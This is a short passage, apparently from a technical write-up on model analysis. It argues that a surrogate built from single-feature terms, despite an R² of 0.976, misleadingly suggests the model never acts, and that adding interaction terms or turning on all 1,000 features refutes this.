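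The list of single-feature terms doesn't meet that standard, despite its R² of 0.976. It never predicts a score above 1,005, so a researcher using it would conclude that the model never acts. Adding the four missing terms raises the maximum to 1,010, and turning on all 1,000 features disproves the claim.
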